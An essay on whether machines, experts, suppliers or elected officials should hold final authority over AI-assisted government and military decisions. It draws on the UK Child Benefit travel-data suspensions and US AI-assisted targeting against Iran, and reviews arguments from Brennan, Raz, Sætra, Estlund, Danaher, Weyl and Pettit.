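# Technocracy and Democratic Authority over AI Decisions in Government and Defence

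## What it means to have the final say over an AI decision

Governments now use computer systems, many of them built on artificial intelligence (AI), to help decide who receives a welfare payment and, in war, what to bomb. The final say over such decisions must rest with the machine itself, the experts who run it, the company that built it, or officials who answer to voters. Political theorists have argued over a version of this choice for two centuries. Technocracy is rule by people chosen for technical competence rather than by election, and the term now also covers rule by technical systems. The alternative is democratic authority, the right to decide that comes from election, law and accountability to the people governed.

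In August 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began a large search for parents who had moved abroad but were still receiving Child Benefit, a weekly payment to about 6.9 million families. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compared HMRC's claimant records with airline passenger data and sent back the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for a long time. After a few checks, HMRC immediately suspended their payments and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK. It opened 23,794 of these enquiries, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

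Most of the claimants turned out to qualify for the money. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, wrote to a parliamentary committee that by late July 2026 staff had closed about 23,700 cases and found some 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 (39%) ineligible. In Northern Ireland, where some travellers fly out and return through the Republic across the land border, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible. The system used simple data matching, without machine learning.

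The other case is the US air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Commanders chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Maven also runs Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, and that after a strike it goes through the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user orders a strike. The software draws a yellow box around a possible target, and the user compares the available aircraft or missiles by time, distance and fuel, then orders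 the strike from the same screen. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as CSIS thinks was possible before Maven. CSIS also holds that the faster process is no less rigorous, but it relies partly on Palantir's own documents, and that claim needs independent evidence.

### Three questions

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opened a study of military software with the quotation. Cooper's promise is about whether a person or a machine decides. It does not cover whether that person should be an expert or an elected official, or whether the company that supplies the machine may limit what the state does with it, though people tend to treat all three as one question.

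The usual way to tell whether a person or a machine decides is to separate software that advises from weapons that act. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a scholar and former naval intelligence officer, classes Claude and Maven as decision-support systems, which supply information to human planners, rather than automated weapons, which can select or engage targets by themselves. The retired Air Force general David Deptula drew a similar line for the military news site Task & Purpose, between AI that supports the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) and AI that controls it. The standard safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve each machine output before it takes effect. But according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses told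 Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not amount to control when the software leaves so little time to intervene. They were partly worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. Cooper's sentence is therefore good evidence of what the US military has declared but weak evidence of how people use these systems in practice.

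People made nearly every choice in the Child Benefit case, so the question it raises is whether experts or elected officials have the final say. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked up each flagged claimant in payroll tax records and dropped those who still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then found that trained staff would not be free for the full rollout. It hired temporary workers, judged the payroll check too hard for them, and moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff made that decision at a workshop in May 2025, and HMRC told the National Audit Office that they had "felt empowered" to do so. Internal auditors later found that no senior official was responsible for the whole scheme. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did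 with the names.

The newest of the three questions is whether the supplier or the state has the final say. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, demanded a contract that would allow "any lawful use" of Claude, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic refused to give up its terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the dispute went to court. The company wanted to keep a private veto, which is a supplier's power to forbid a government use that the law allows. HMRC faced no such veto. Its supplier was another ministry, which had warned that travel data alone could not establish where anyone lived, but had no right to be told that HMRC had dropped its main safeguard.

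Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. A country could ban machines from making any decisions and still leave every decision to unelected officials. A recently elected president could let autonomous weapons select targets.

### Advising, deciding, setting the rules, stopping

"The final say" sounds like a single power. In practice it breaks into at least four, and different people often hold them.

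The power to set the rules a system follows is the easiest to overlook. The people at the HMRC workshop didn't rule on any family's claim, yet they did more than any caseworker to determine who lost money that autumn. One rule changed without anyone choosing it. The pilot had searched twelve months of travel records but the rollout searched five years, and HMRC noticed only after the letters had gone out. Presidents also hold this power. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on testing and deploying autonomous weapons, by early September 2026. A president can shape thousands of strikes through such an order without approving any of them.

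Someone may also decide a case without having any say in the rules. An officer who approves a target did not choose the data sources, the ranking criteria or the age of the map. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part. Either way, an officer with an outdated map has the right to decide but lacks the knowledge to decide well.

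A classic source for the difference between deciding and stopping is Book XI of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*. Montesquieu separated the power of resolving, which is the right to ordain something or amend what others have ordained, from the power of rejecting, which is the right to annul what another has resolved. The tribunes of ancient Rome held only the power of rejecting. He added that when someone with only a veto approves a measure, they are merely saying that they do not intend to use the veto. Much human review of AI works this way. A reviewer who can only accept or refuse what the machine proposes has the tribune's power, so saying that they "make the decision" overstates their role. Anthropic's power was also of this kind, since it could withhold Claude from a use but could not order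 a strike or call one off.

Montesquieu argued that executive action mostly deals with immediate matters, and that the Roman tribunes' power to halt it did great harm. He thought a legislature should instead examine afterwards how the executive has carried out the laws. Parliament did this with Child Benefit, through its auditors and a committee, but too late for families whose payments had stopped in September. They had to rely on contestability, the practical ability of those affected to challenge a decision and have it changed. They could send in evidence, ask for a reconsideration or appeal, though claimants who had travelled to most European countries first had to get through a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments, a small change that shifted a fair amount of power from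 the agency to them.

Advice is formally the weakest of the four powers, but it can still shape decisions in practice. A commander who has to get through a thousand targets in a day will mostly consider what is on the list, in the order it is listed.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

Power is the ability to bring about or prevent an outcome, while authority is the right to decide. The economists Aghion and Tirole developed a formal theory of the difference in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions, which this report calls power. In their account, real authority depends on who has the information. A superior with too much to review or too little time keeps the right to overrule a subordinate but loses the ability to do so. Their theory is about firms, but the mechanism applies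 easily to an officer reviewing an AI system's ranked list. Power can also matter when nobody exercises it. Republican theorists (the name is unrelated to the US party) use the term "domination" for exposure to another's unchecked power, and they object to it even when the powerful behave well.

Writers on AI use "legitimacy" in two senses without always distinguishing them. In moral philosophy, an authority is legitimate if it has a justified claim to rule. In much of social science, following the German sociologist Max Weber, it is legitimate if the people under it believe that it has such a claim. Whether people accept a decision does not settle whether it is justified. The National Audit Office found that the Child Benefit scheme had damaged public trust, which is a finding about acceptance. Showing that the suspensions were wrong requires a separate argument about what the state owes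 to people who have claimed honestly.

Political scientists who study the European Union divide legitimacy further, by its source. Vivien Schmidt and Matthew Wood give the definitions in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019):

- Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and from governments' responsiveness to them.
- Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process: whether policy-makers are accountable, and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open.
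- Output legitimacy comes from results, that is, from policies that work.

HMRC could claim input legitimacy because an Act of Parliament allowed the data sharing, and output legitimacy because the pilot suggested savings of £14 for every £1 spent. It failed on throughput legitimacy, which also made the results worse. The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, rather than the £128 million initially assumed for the year, and staff had to handle more than 22,500 calls from claimants.

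### From technocracy to algocracy

The idea that those who know should rule goes back at least to Plato's philosopher-kings. Its modern form owes most to Henri de Saint-Simon, a French aristocrat who in 1819 asked readers to imagine that France had lost its three thousand best scientists, artists and artisans overnight. He thought the country would become a body without a soul, but that it could lose thirty thousand princes, ministers, prelates and rich landowners without political harm. In the society he envisioned, government in the old sense would shrink, and competent people would administer production for the general good.

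Jańczuk (2026), in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the word "technocracy", which came a century later, is often credited to William Henry Smyth, an engineer who used it to mean the coordination of science, technology and skill in the national management of industry. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the economist Thorstein Veblen proposed that technicians and workers replace the absentee owners of big business. During the Depression, Howard Scott's organisation, Technocracy Inc., turned such ideas into a movement. It wanted experts to run the whole economy and energy certificates to replace money, so that goods would be priced by the energy used to make them. It also adopted insignia, a salute and a military bearing, and Jańczuk attributes the movement's failure to its resemblance to fascism.

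Weber had meanwhile seen that technocracy can arise without a movement to promote it. He argued that bureaucracy is rule through knowledge. Officials have the training and the files, so the elected minister who is supposed to be in charge is an amateur facing experts. Weber still wanted politicians to choose the ends and officials to supply the means. In *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that this division was breaking down. Advanced states increasingly justified themselves by keeping the economy running smoothly, so they treated questions about how people want to live as technical problems and took them out of public discussion. Habermas proposed instead a continuing exchange in which experts and the public correct each other. The HMRC workshop is a small example of what he feared. It settled how many honest families may lose their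 income for a time so that the state can catch one that has moved abroad, and it treated this moral and political question as a staffing problem.

The newest term, "algocracy", came from the sociologist A. Aneesh. Tagiew (2020), in *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like*, dates it to Aneesh's work of 2006 and lists half a dozen other names for the same thing, including "algorithmic regulation" and "government by algorithm". Aneesh was studying labour spread across continents, where managers could not supervise workers in person. *Global Labor* (2009) distinguishes three ways of organising such work by what governs it, which is legal-rational norms in a bureaucracy, price in a market, and programming in an algocracy. A clerk can bend or ignore a rule in an office manual, but cannot submit a digital form that requires a postcode without entering one. The philosopher John Danaher later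 used the word to name a threat to democratic legitimacy, and it now covers any government in which algorithms structure or take public decisions. Enthusiasts and critics both tend to forget Tagiew's point that algorithms have only the goals human engineers put in, so an algocracy still depends on somebody's preferences.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

People who argue about who should have authority over AI systems draw on very different kinds of evidence, and they often claim too much for the kind they have. A philosophical argument can show who ought to have the right to decide, if one accepts its premises, but not whether an officer with only a minute to decide is in control. Psychologists can roughly test that by giving people faulty machine advice and counting how often they follow it. But these error rates can't establish who should have the right to decide, and results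 from laboratory volunteers may not hold for soldiers in combat.

Statutes, policies and company terms reliably show what an institution has committed itself to, as with Cooper's promise, but they are poor evidence of what it does. Court records are better evidence of conduct because parties must produce documents and answer each other's claims. But a judge rules on what the law allows, usually on the narrowest ground available, and the law may be bad or may not cover the issue.

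The best evidence on conduct comes from close study of a system in use. The National Audit Office was able to establish who dropped the payroll check, when and why, which no experiment would have uncovered. But it studied one scheme in one agency and depended on that agency's records. HMRC could not tell it how long, on average, eligible families had waited for their payments to resume. Armed forces disclose far less than tax offices do. Opinion surveys measure whether people accept a practice, which is only one sense of legitimacy. If most people would let an algorithm stop a neighbour's benefit, a government could probably introduce the practice without much public opposition.

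## The case for letting the most competent decide, and its critics

The technocratic argument needs only three premises:

1. Some political questions have better and worse answers (the truth tenet).
2. Some people, or some machines, find the better answers more reliably than others (the knowledge tenet).
3. Those who find the better answers more reliably should decide (the authority tenet).

The names come from the debate over epistocracy, or political power distributed according to knowledge. A post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians lists the tenets in this order. Anyone who accepts all three should let a minister, a caseworker or a computer decide whether a family keeps its benefit, depending on which gets the most such cases right.

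An auditor can test the knowledge tenet by giving officials and a machine the same files and counting the mistakes, but evidence cannot support the authority tenet, which is a moral claim. Many democrats have instead attacked the other two tenets. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) describes some who hold that political answers are a matter of personal preference and others who hold that knowledge of the answers is spread evenly. Neither objection helps much with a factual question, such as whether a particular family lives in Britain. *Why Not Epistocracy*, by the philosopher David Estlund (2003), grants that some citizens are wiser than others but denies that they should rule, so the dispute is about the authority tenet.

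### Why competence might give a right to decide

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that none of these verdicts would have any authority, even if the defendant happened to be guilty and other juries were careful. He concludes that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision that is incompetent or comes from an incompetent body. He calls this the competence principle and uses it mainly to argue that only citizens who can show some political competence should vote, but he also applies it to police officers, judges, bureaucrats and ministers.

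For AI in government, extending Brennan's principle to officials matters more than extending it to voters. A claimant cannot take her case to a rival benefits office, so under the principle she has a right to a competent decision from this one. That seems to support using a machine if it decides more competently than the staff do. But the principle applies to each decision, so a good average does not excuse a bad one. A claimant who is refused because the machine confused her with someone of the same name can object just as the defendant did, however well the machine handled everyone else. The principle also concerns how a decision was reached, not whether it was correct, so it is hard to apply to a system when nobody can describe how it reaches its decisions.

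Brennan's case for competence is more limited than his critics sometimes suppose. In a comment on the economics site Econlib (2011), he distinguished the authority tenet from an "anti-authority tenet", by which someone's incompetence is a reason not to make other people accept their power. This principle would justify stopping a careless official from deciding claims, but not giving that power to another person or a machine. Brennan also concedes that epistocracy is unjust in one respect, because reasonable people can object to how it distributes power. He thinks it is less unjust than universal suffrage and would probably produce better results.

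The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more general test, which can be applied to a machine as easily as to a parliament. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) argues that subjecting one's will to another's is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what they already have reason to do if they follow the authority's directives than if they follow their own judgement. He calls this the normal justification thesis. The directives should rest on reasons that already apply to those people, and should replace their judgement rather than add one more consideration to it. If a caseworker wants to pay everyone who is entitled and nobody else, and would come closer to this by following a machine than by reading the file herself, she should let its decision replace her own. A colleague with a better record than the machine has no such reason to follow it. Authority of this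 kind therefore varies with the person and the task.

Raz's test suits the technocrat because the caseworker need only know how well the machine has done, not how it reasons. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that she must still be able to judge its record for herself, which becomes harder the further its abilities exceed hers. An auditor can find out where a family lives, but it is much harder to establish whether a machine's tax policy was the best one available, because nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the same worry, arguing that people authorise their rulers conditionally, and that the condition would lapse if nobody felt qualified to resist a judgement they believed to be superintelligent.

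Raz limited the thesis to matters on which it is more important to get the answer right than to decide for oneself. Supporters of democracy think that many political questions fall outside that limit. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* goes further and argues that the thesis is the wrong test for democratic governments. One good reason to agree is that most of us think a tax expert has to pay a new tax if parliament adopted it fairly, even if she knows it is a mistake and knows more about it than any member of parliament.

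### A box that makes good policy

The fullest defence of handing policy to AI comes from the Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) asks whether a society should use a hypothetical "magical decision box" that takes in goals and constraints and returns policies. In his example, rigorous tests show that the box does much better than human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how.

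Sætra argues for letting the most competent decide, on three grounds. First, a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those are. Second, it should adopt the policies that do best by that standard. Third, AI is better than people at finding such policies in certain areas, including engineering and complex economic problems. He assumes the third without arguing for it, and says that readers may treat the paper as void until it comes true. His main example was the AI Economist, a system that set taxes in a simulated economy and both raised productivity and reduced inequality there. AI has become far more capable since 2020, which makes the assumption easier to grant for problems with a checkable answer, but a simulated economy still contains only what its programmers put in.

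He considers five objections:

- People need to take part in politics to live well. Sætra replies that most people have little part in policy now, and that a politics confined to basic values would be easier to join.
- People will not see a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. He answers that they could help to design the algorithms. In a project called WeBuildAI, participants did this for a service that delivers donated food, and it became both more efficient and, in their eyes, fairer.
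- Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Taken literally, he says, this would rule out brake assistance in cars and software that detects financial fraud.
- Nobody can follow the machine's reasoning. Politicians cannot follow their economists' reasoning either, and can judge both by results.
- Nobody would be accountable for its decisions. The law could hold the producers responsible, or a human council could supervise the machine and answer for it.

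Most of these replies argue that the machine would be no worse than existing governments. That is a fair answer to someone who idealises existing democracies, but it sets a low standard. The council is the weakest part of the proposal, because its members would have to supervise a system they are assumed not to understand. They could check whether it met its targets, but would struggle to explain why it had failed or predict what it would do next.

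Sætra calls the defence shallow partly because he leaves out bias, privacy and individual freedom, and he attaches conditions to it. Citizens must keep democratic control of society's basic values. There must be backups, people must be able to step in when the system fails or when society wants less of it, and someone must watch for bias and other unintended effects. The Covid-19 pandemic, for example, disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour. He admits that giving power to AI partly means giving it to the companies that build it, most of which seek profit. He insists on supervision because real systems come from people with interests of their own, though he thinks no group would have grounds to object to the box's rule if it had come from God.

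### How bad is a wrongful denial?

Sætra's test of the box was whether it did better than the experts. An invented example shows how much "better than the experts" can leave unspecified. Suppose a benefits agency has its officials and a machine decide the same claims, and later establishes the truth about each one. The table gives the errors per 100 claims. The last column counts a wrongful payment as 1 and a wrongful denial as *w*.

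| | Wrongly denied | Wrongly paid | All errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2*w* + 6 |
| Machine | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4*w* + 1 |

The machine makes three fewer errors than the officials, so a technocrat who counts errors will choose it. But it also refuses twice as many entitled families. If refusing an entitled family is *w* times as bad as paying one that is not entitled, the weighted error total is 4*w* + 1 for the machine and 2*w* + 6 for the officials, so the machine's is lower when *w* is below 2.5. When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the totals are 5 for the machine and 8 for the officials, but when a wrongful refusal is five times as bad, they are 21 and 16.

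The agency could not determine *w* by measuring the errors more accurately. Research can help, for instance by showing how many families fall behind on the rent after a wrongful denial, or how much wrongly paid money the agency later recovers. But someone must still decide how much a family's missed rent matters compared with a loss to taxpayers, and reasonable people will disagree. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that there is no established science of which goal a society should optimise for.

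The technocrat can reply that engineers can usually make such a machine more lenient. Suppose that on another setting it wrongly denies 1 claim and wrongly pays 5. It then makes fewer errors of both kinds than the officials, so it beats them whatever *w* is. This is a strong case for using the machine, and a critic who still prefers the officials needs a reason unrelated to errors. But the agency must still choose between the two settings, and the strict one is better only if *w* is below about 1.3, so the engineer who picks the setting takes a position on *w*, perhaps without noticing.

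A single *w* also counts all wrongful denials equally. The strict machine's total would be the same whether its four wrongful denials fell on a random mix of claimants or only on people whose names it transliterates badly.

HMRC faced the same choice when it stopped Child Benefit payments before asking for evidence. Given how the cases turned out, this made sense only if stopping two ineligible claims was worth interrupting payments to about three eligible families. HMRC could not have known this ratio in advance, but deciding to suspend payments first meant accepting some ratio.

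### "What makes you boss?"

As AI improves, some old objections to rule by experts get weaker. Rost recalls that the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by "guardians" partly because no group had ever shown that it had the knowledge needed to rule. A very capable AI might have that knowledge. Estlund's objection does not depend on anyone's ignorance, so better AI does not weaken it.

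Estlund put the objection most simply in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound (2006). As Estlund reads him, Caplan might say that economists know best and so should have more votes. Estlund calls this the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule as long as Catholicism was true. Few people would accept that, and the argument is no better for economists or computers. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund adds that most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise alone does not supply one.

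Estlund thinks that expertise can justify authority if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, meaning acceptable to a wide range of people whose views are neither crazy nor vicious, even if many of those views are wrong. That range includes someone who doubts that the pope has special moral knowledge, whether or not the pope has it, but excludes a man who objects that he has not been made king.

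In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund applies this test to John Stuart Mill's moderate proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that a better-educated population would probably govern itself more wisely. But that doesn't mean giving the educated part of a population more power would lead to wiser government, because the people who get an education may share some other trait that damages their judgement. If they were more racist than everyone else, for example, their racism might cancel out the benefit of their schooling. Estlund only needs to show that a reasonable person could suspect this, because people under Mill's plan would then have to obey on grounds they can reasonably reject.

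A machine has no social class, but its designers do, and it learns from records that people made. Sætra hopes that computers might escape the biases of human technocrats, but accepts that human faults often reappear in algorithms. Still, one can test a machine on thousands of cases with known answers, which one cannot do with graduates as a class. If it gets enough of them right, a reasonable person would find it hard to deny that it is good at identifying who lives in the country. The same person could easily reject its rating of how bad a wrongful denial is, because there are no known answers to test that rating against. Estlund's standard therefore seems to allow a machine to find facts but not to set *w*.

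Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to epistocracy would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Reasonable people do reject majority rule, and Brennan asks why any of his fellow voters should be even a tiny fraction of his boss. A democrat can answer that equal votes do not require anyone to accept that somebody else knows better, but this is at most a partial answer, because the outvoted minority still has to obey. Lippert-Rasmussen makes the narrower point that Estlund's argument does not rule out every form of epistocracy. A government might defer to experts on a few decisions for a limited time without creating a ruling class. Most uses of AI in government look more like this than like Mill's plan.

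A technocrat can reply to Estlund that an elected parliament sets the goals and the machine only finds the means. This is a good reply, but it gives up the authority tenet, because the machine's accuracy becomes a reason for parliament to delegate a task to it and doesn't give it a right to decide. The main question is then how much authority parliament hands over along with the task.

A similar question arises when experts choose the values that an AI system follows. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider the objections that this gives experts illegitimate authority and that it illegitimately coerces the system's users. They think the coercion objection is more promising, but only if its supporters can show that a system's values really coerce its users and that a democratic process would solve this problem when an expert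 one could not. Coercion is easier to show in government than in a consumer product, because people can close a chatbot they dislike but can't opt out of an agency's demand for repayment.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher (2016) builds on Estlund's argument, replacing the educated elite with algorithms. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both, even when the results are good. He calls this worry opacity and separates it from the more familiar worry about governments collecting data in secret. A system can be opaque even when nothing is hidden, if its workings are too complicated for anyone to follow.

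Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each new item to any shelf with space. Unrelated products sit side by side, so workers can find them only by following a route that the algorithm plots. The system wastes less space than a human arrangement would, and the workers know what it is for. But Danaher thinks that knowing a system's purpose is not enough when the state uses it to coerce people. Those people need not understand every detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors that lead to a decision. He sees three obstacles: secrecy laws protect many systems, machine learning produces rules that even programmers cannot explain, and each new algorithm is built on many older ones.

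One response is resistance, meaning to block or dismantle such systems. Danaher rejects it because the benefits are too great. Short-staffed tax agencies, for example, can use algorithms to find evasion that people would miss, and some writers hope that automation would also leave less room for officials' prejudice and arbitrary power. He therefore turns to accommodation, which would keep the systems and help people to understand them. He examines four ways of doing this and doubts them all:

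- Human review fails if reviewers cannot interpret the system. If experts can interpret it, everyone else, including the courts, must rely on the experts, and epistocracy returns.
- Drugs or implants that improve people's thinking might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but would not let anyone follow a system with billions of data points.
- Citizens could record officials as officials record them, but more recordings would not explain an algorithm.
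- People could have AI assistants of their own. Others would design those assistants, and large institutions would still have more data. In chess, the best teams of people and computers were those in which the person deferred to the computer.

Danaher thinks a combination of review and enhancement has the best chance, but he is not optimistic about it. AI assistants have since become common, and they help more than he expected with one part of the problem, since a claimant can now have a 14-page letter explained to her in a minute. But they can't tell her which factors the agency used if the agency keeps them secret.

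Sætra answers that a new tax system should be judged by its results, not by how the economists arrived at it. The technocrat can add that citizens should understand the goals, because they choose them, but can leave the means to whatever works. Danaher responds that existing government is also too hard to understand, and that this is no excuse for making it worse. He is right about that, but his argument rests on the premise that legitimacy requires understanding, which someone who judges governments purely by results will not accept. The Child Benefit case also suggests that opacity is only part of the problem, because that scheme did a great deal of harm even though anyone could understand how it worked.

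### What the designers leave out

The economist Glen Weyl (2019) attacks the reply about goals and means in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*. He defines technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should run most of policy, while the public judges only the final outcomes. This is close to what Sætra recommends. Weyl objects that every formal system leaves out something important that its designers did not foresee, and that people outside their circle often know what it is. If those people may speak only about outcomes, no one can correct the system until it has caused harm.

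Weyl draws his evidence from history. In the early 1930s Soviet leaders dismissed warnings of famine in Ukraine as nationalist distortions until it was too late. After the Second World War, economic planners relied on a historical relationship between unemployment and inflation, and underestimated how far businesses would change their behaviour in response. In the 1970s unemployment and inflation were both high at once. Weyl chose these failures, and he mentions that technocracy has also had a few great successes, so his examples don't show how often experts do worse than the alternative. Historians also dispute his view that the famine was unintended. It took place under a dictatorship that punished people for reporting bad news, so it is better evidence for the value of free criticism than against relying on experts.

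The mechanism is convincing all the same. Anyone living near the Irish border could have told HMRC why flight records would mislead it there.

Weyl wants as much technical work as before, but he wants designers to give up some optimality, meaning performance by the system's own measure, for more fidelity and legibility. Fidelity is how much of the real world the system captures, and legibility is how easily outsiders can understand and criticise it. The two conflict because a more faithful model is usually more complicated. He observes that experts communicate with each other through papers and seminars rather than votes and "likes", which suggests they know how much votes and likes leave out. He applies the same criticism to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the right goals. To him it resembles asking how to make a genius dictator serve the public, when the better question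 is how to avoid having a dictator.

*Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, begins by observing that nobody defends technocracy, and that the word may just be a rude name for evidence-based policy. The objection has some merit, because Weyl's definition covers both careful randomised trials and the planned city of Brasília. A technocrat could also point out that the harm in the Child Benefit case came after HMRC dropped its payroll check, a good technical safeguard. On this view, bad methods should be replaced with better ones, with elected politicians setting the goals and pilot schemes revealing mistakes early. But pilot schemes measure only what their designers thought to measure, so they reduce Weyl's problem without removing it.

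### Can ends and means be separated?

The technocrat answers Estlund, Danaher and Weyl in the same way, by saying that elected bodies choose the ends and machines choose only the means. Sætra's version of technocracy is compatible with democracy only because of this division. Jańczuk cites the political theorist Stefan Rummens for a stronger form, in which experts also define the common good. Sætra rejects that form and says that technicians must not set society's goals.

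His own example shows how hard the line is to draw. He suggests that AI could control traffic lights and speed limits to keep traffic moving while minimising casualties. Beyond some point these goals conflict, and the system cannot set a speed limit until someone specifies how many minutes of delay are worth preventing one death. If parliament has asked only for "safe and efficient roads", an engineer will have to supply that number. Sætra partly concedes this when he writes that technical issues are also political.

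Legislatures often leave their goals vague on purpose, because members who disagree about the details can still vote for the same words. Human officials then settle the details case by case, and may do so differently in different offices. A machine has to be given a definite setting from the start. This can be an advantage for democracy, since a number in a program is easier to publish and debate than the habits of a thousand caseworkers, but only if someone publishes the number.

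People also revise their ends when they see what the means involve. A voter may favour a crackdown on benefit fraud, then reconsider on learning that most of the families who lost their payments were eligible. Surveying the public about its values beforehand, or letting people help train the algorithm, would not fully capture such changes, because people would be answering before they knew the consequences. Some means also matter in themselves. An agency may find the same number of ineligible claimants whether it asks for evidence before or after suspending a payment, but the two methods treat honest claimants differently.

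So the separation works only where the goal is definite, people agree on how to weigh the different errors, and someone can check the results soon enough to correct them. A machine that reads handwriting on claim forms comes close to meeting these conditions. Elsewhere, the technocrat can defend the more modest claim that machines may find the facts and apply weights that accountable people have set in public and can change. That would secure most of the gains in accuracy and require politicians to state trade-offs they usually prefer to avoid. A minister could have settled the trade-off in the Child Benefit case without knowing anything about data matching.

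## The case from freedom as non-domination, and its critics

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the republican view of freedom its modern form in *Republicanism* (1997), arguing that people's freedom depends on what others have the power to do to them, whether or not they ever do it. If a benefits agency had a machine that never made a mistake, someone who judges governments only by results would have no complaint, but a republican would still want to know who could change the machine and what a family could do if someone changed it.

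### The kind master

Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. On the most familiar account of freedom, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody obstructs them, so this slave is free. Pettit thinks he is unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. A slave who knows this will watch his master's moods and flatter him to keep him kind.

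Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives Pettit's definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices whenever it likes and without fear of consequences. Freedom as non-domination is the absence of such a power. In Pettit's image, a free person must have open doors and also face "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without consequences.

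Interference can also occur without domination. A man with a drinking problem may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. A tax office takes people's money, but it need not dominate them if they control the terms of taxation.

Defenders of the older account, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that it can explain the example too. They say the slave is unfree because his master is likely to interfere if the flattery stops. The two theories then disagree only about a master who is certain never to interfere. A perfect machine seems to fit that description, but only if everyone who can alter it is also certain never to interfere. Nobody can guarantee that for a real agency, so the republican's question matters even to people who reject republican theory.

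### Sharing control of the state

A state cannot avoid interfering with people. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that it can interfere without dominating them if they share control of it equally. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) explain in *Rule by Automation* that, for Pettit, this control requires equal influence through equal votes in competitive elections. Citizens must also be able to contest particular decisions, alone or in groups, because otherwise the majority could dominate everyone else.

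Influence is not enough, because representatives with different mandates bargain with each other and may settle on something the electorate as a whole does not want. Pettit therefore adds that officials must rely only on reasons that all citizens can accept. Citizens need not deliberate about every decision, because election campaigns and court hearings show which reasons are acceptable.

Pettit offers two rough tests of whether this has worked. People should be able to look each other in the eye without fear or deference, and someone who loses out under a public decision should be able to attribute it to "tough luck" rather than to a hostile will or the influence of the rich and well connected.

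The theory yields three questions to ask about any power:

1. Can whoever holds it use it at will?
2. Do the people it affects share control of it equally?
3. Can any one of them contest a particular use of it and get the decision changed?

Someone who can use power over others at will dominates them. The two remedies are for the public to share control of that power and for individuals to be able to contest its use. Pettit requires both, since shared control protects the public against its officials, and contestation protects a single family against the public.

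### Who dominates when the machine is always right?

A claimant whose payments always arrive is in the same position as a slave with a kind master if those payments could be stopped for no good reason. The power to stop them might lie with the system itself, the agency that operates it or the company that owns it.

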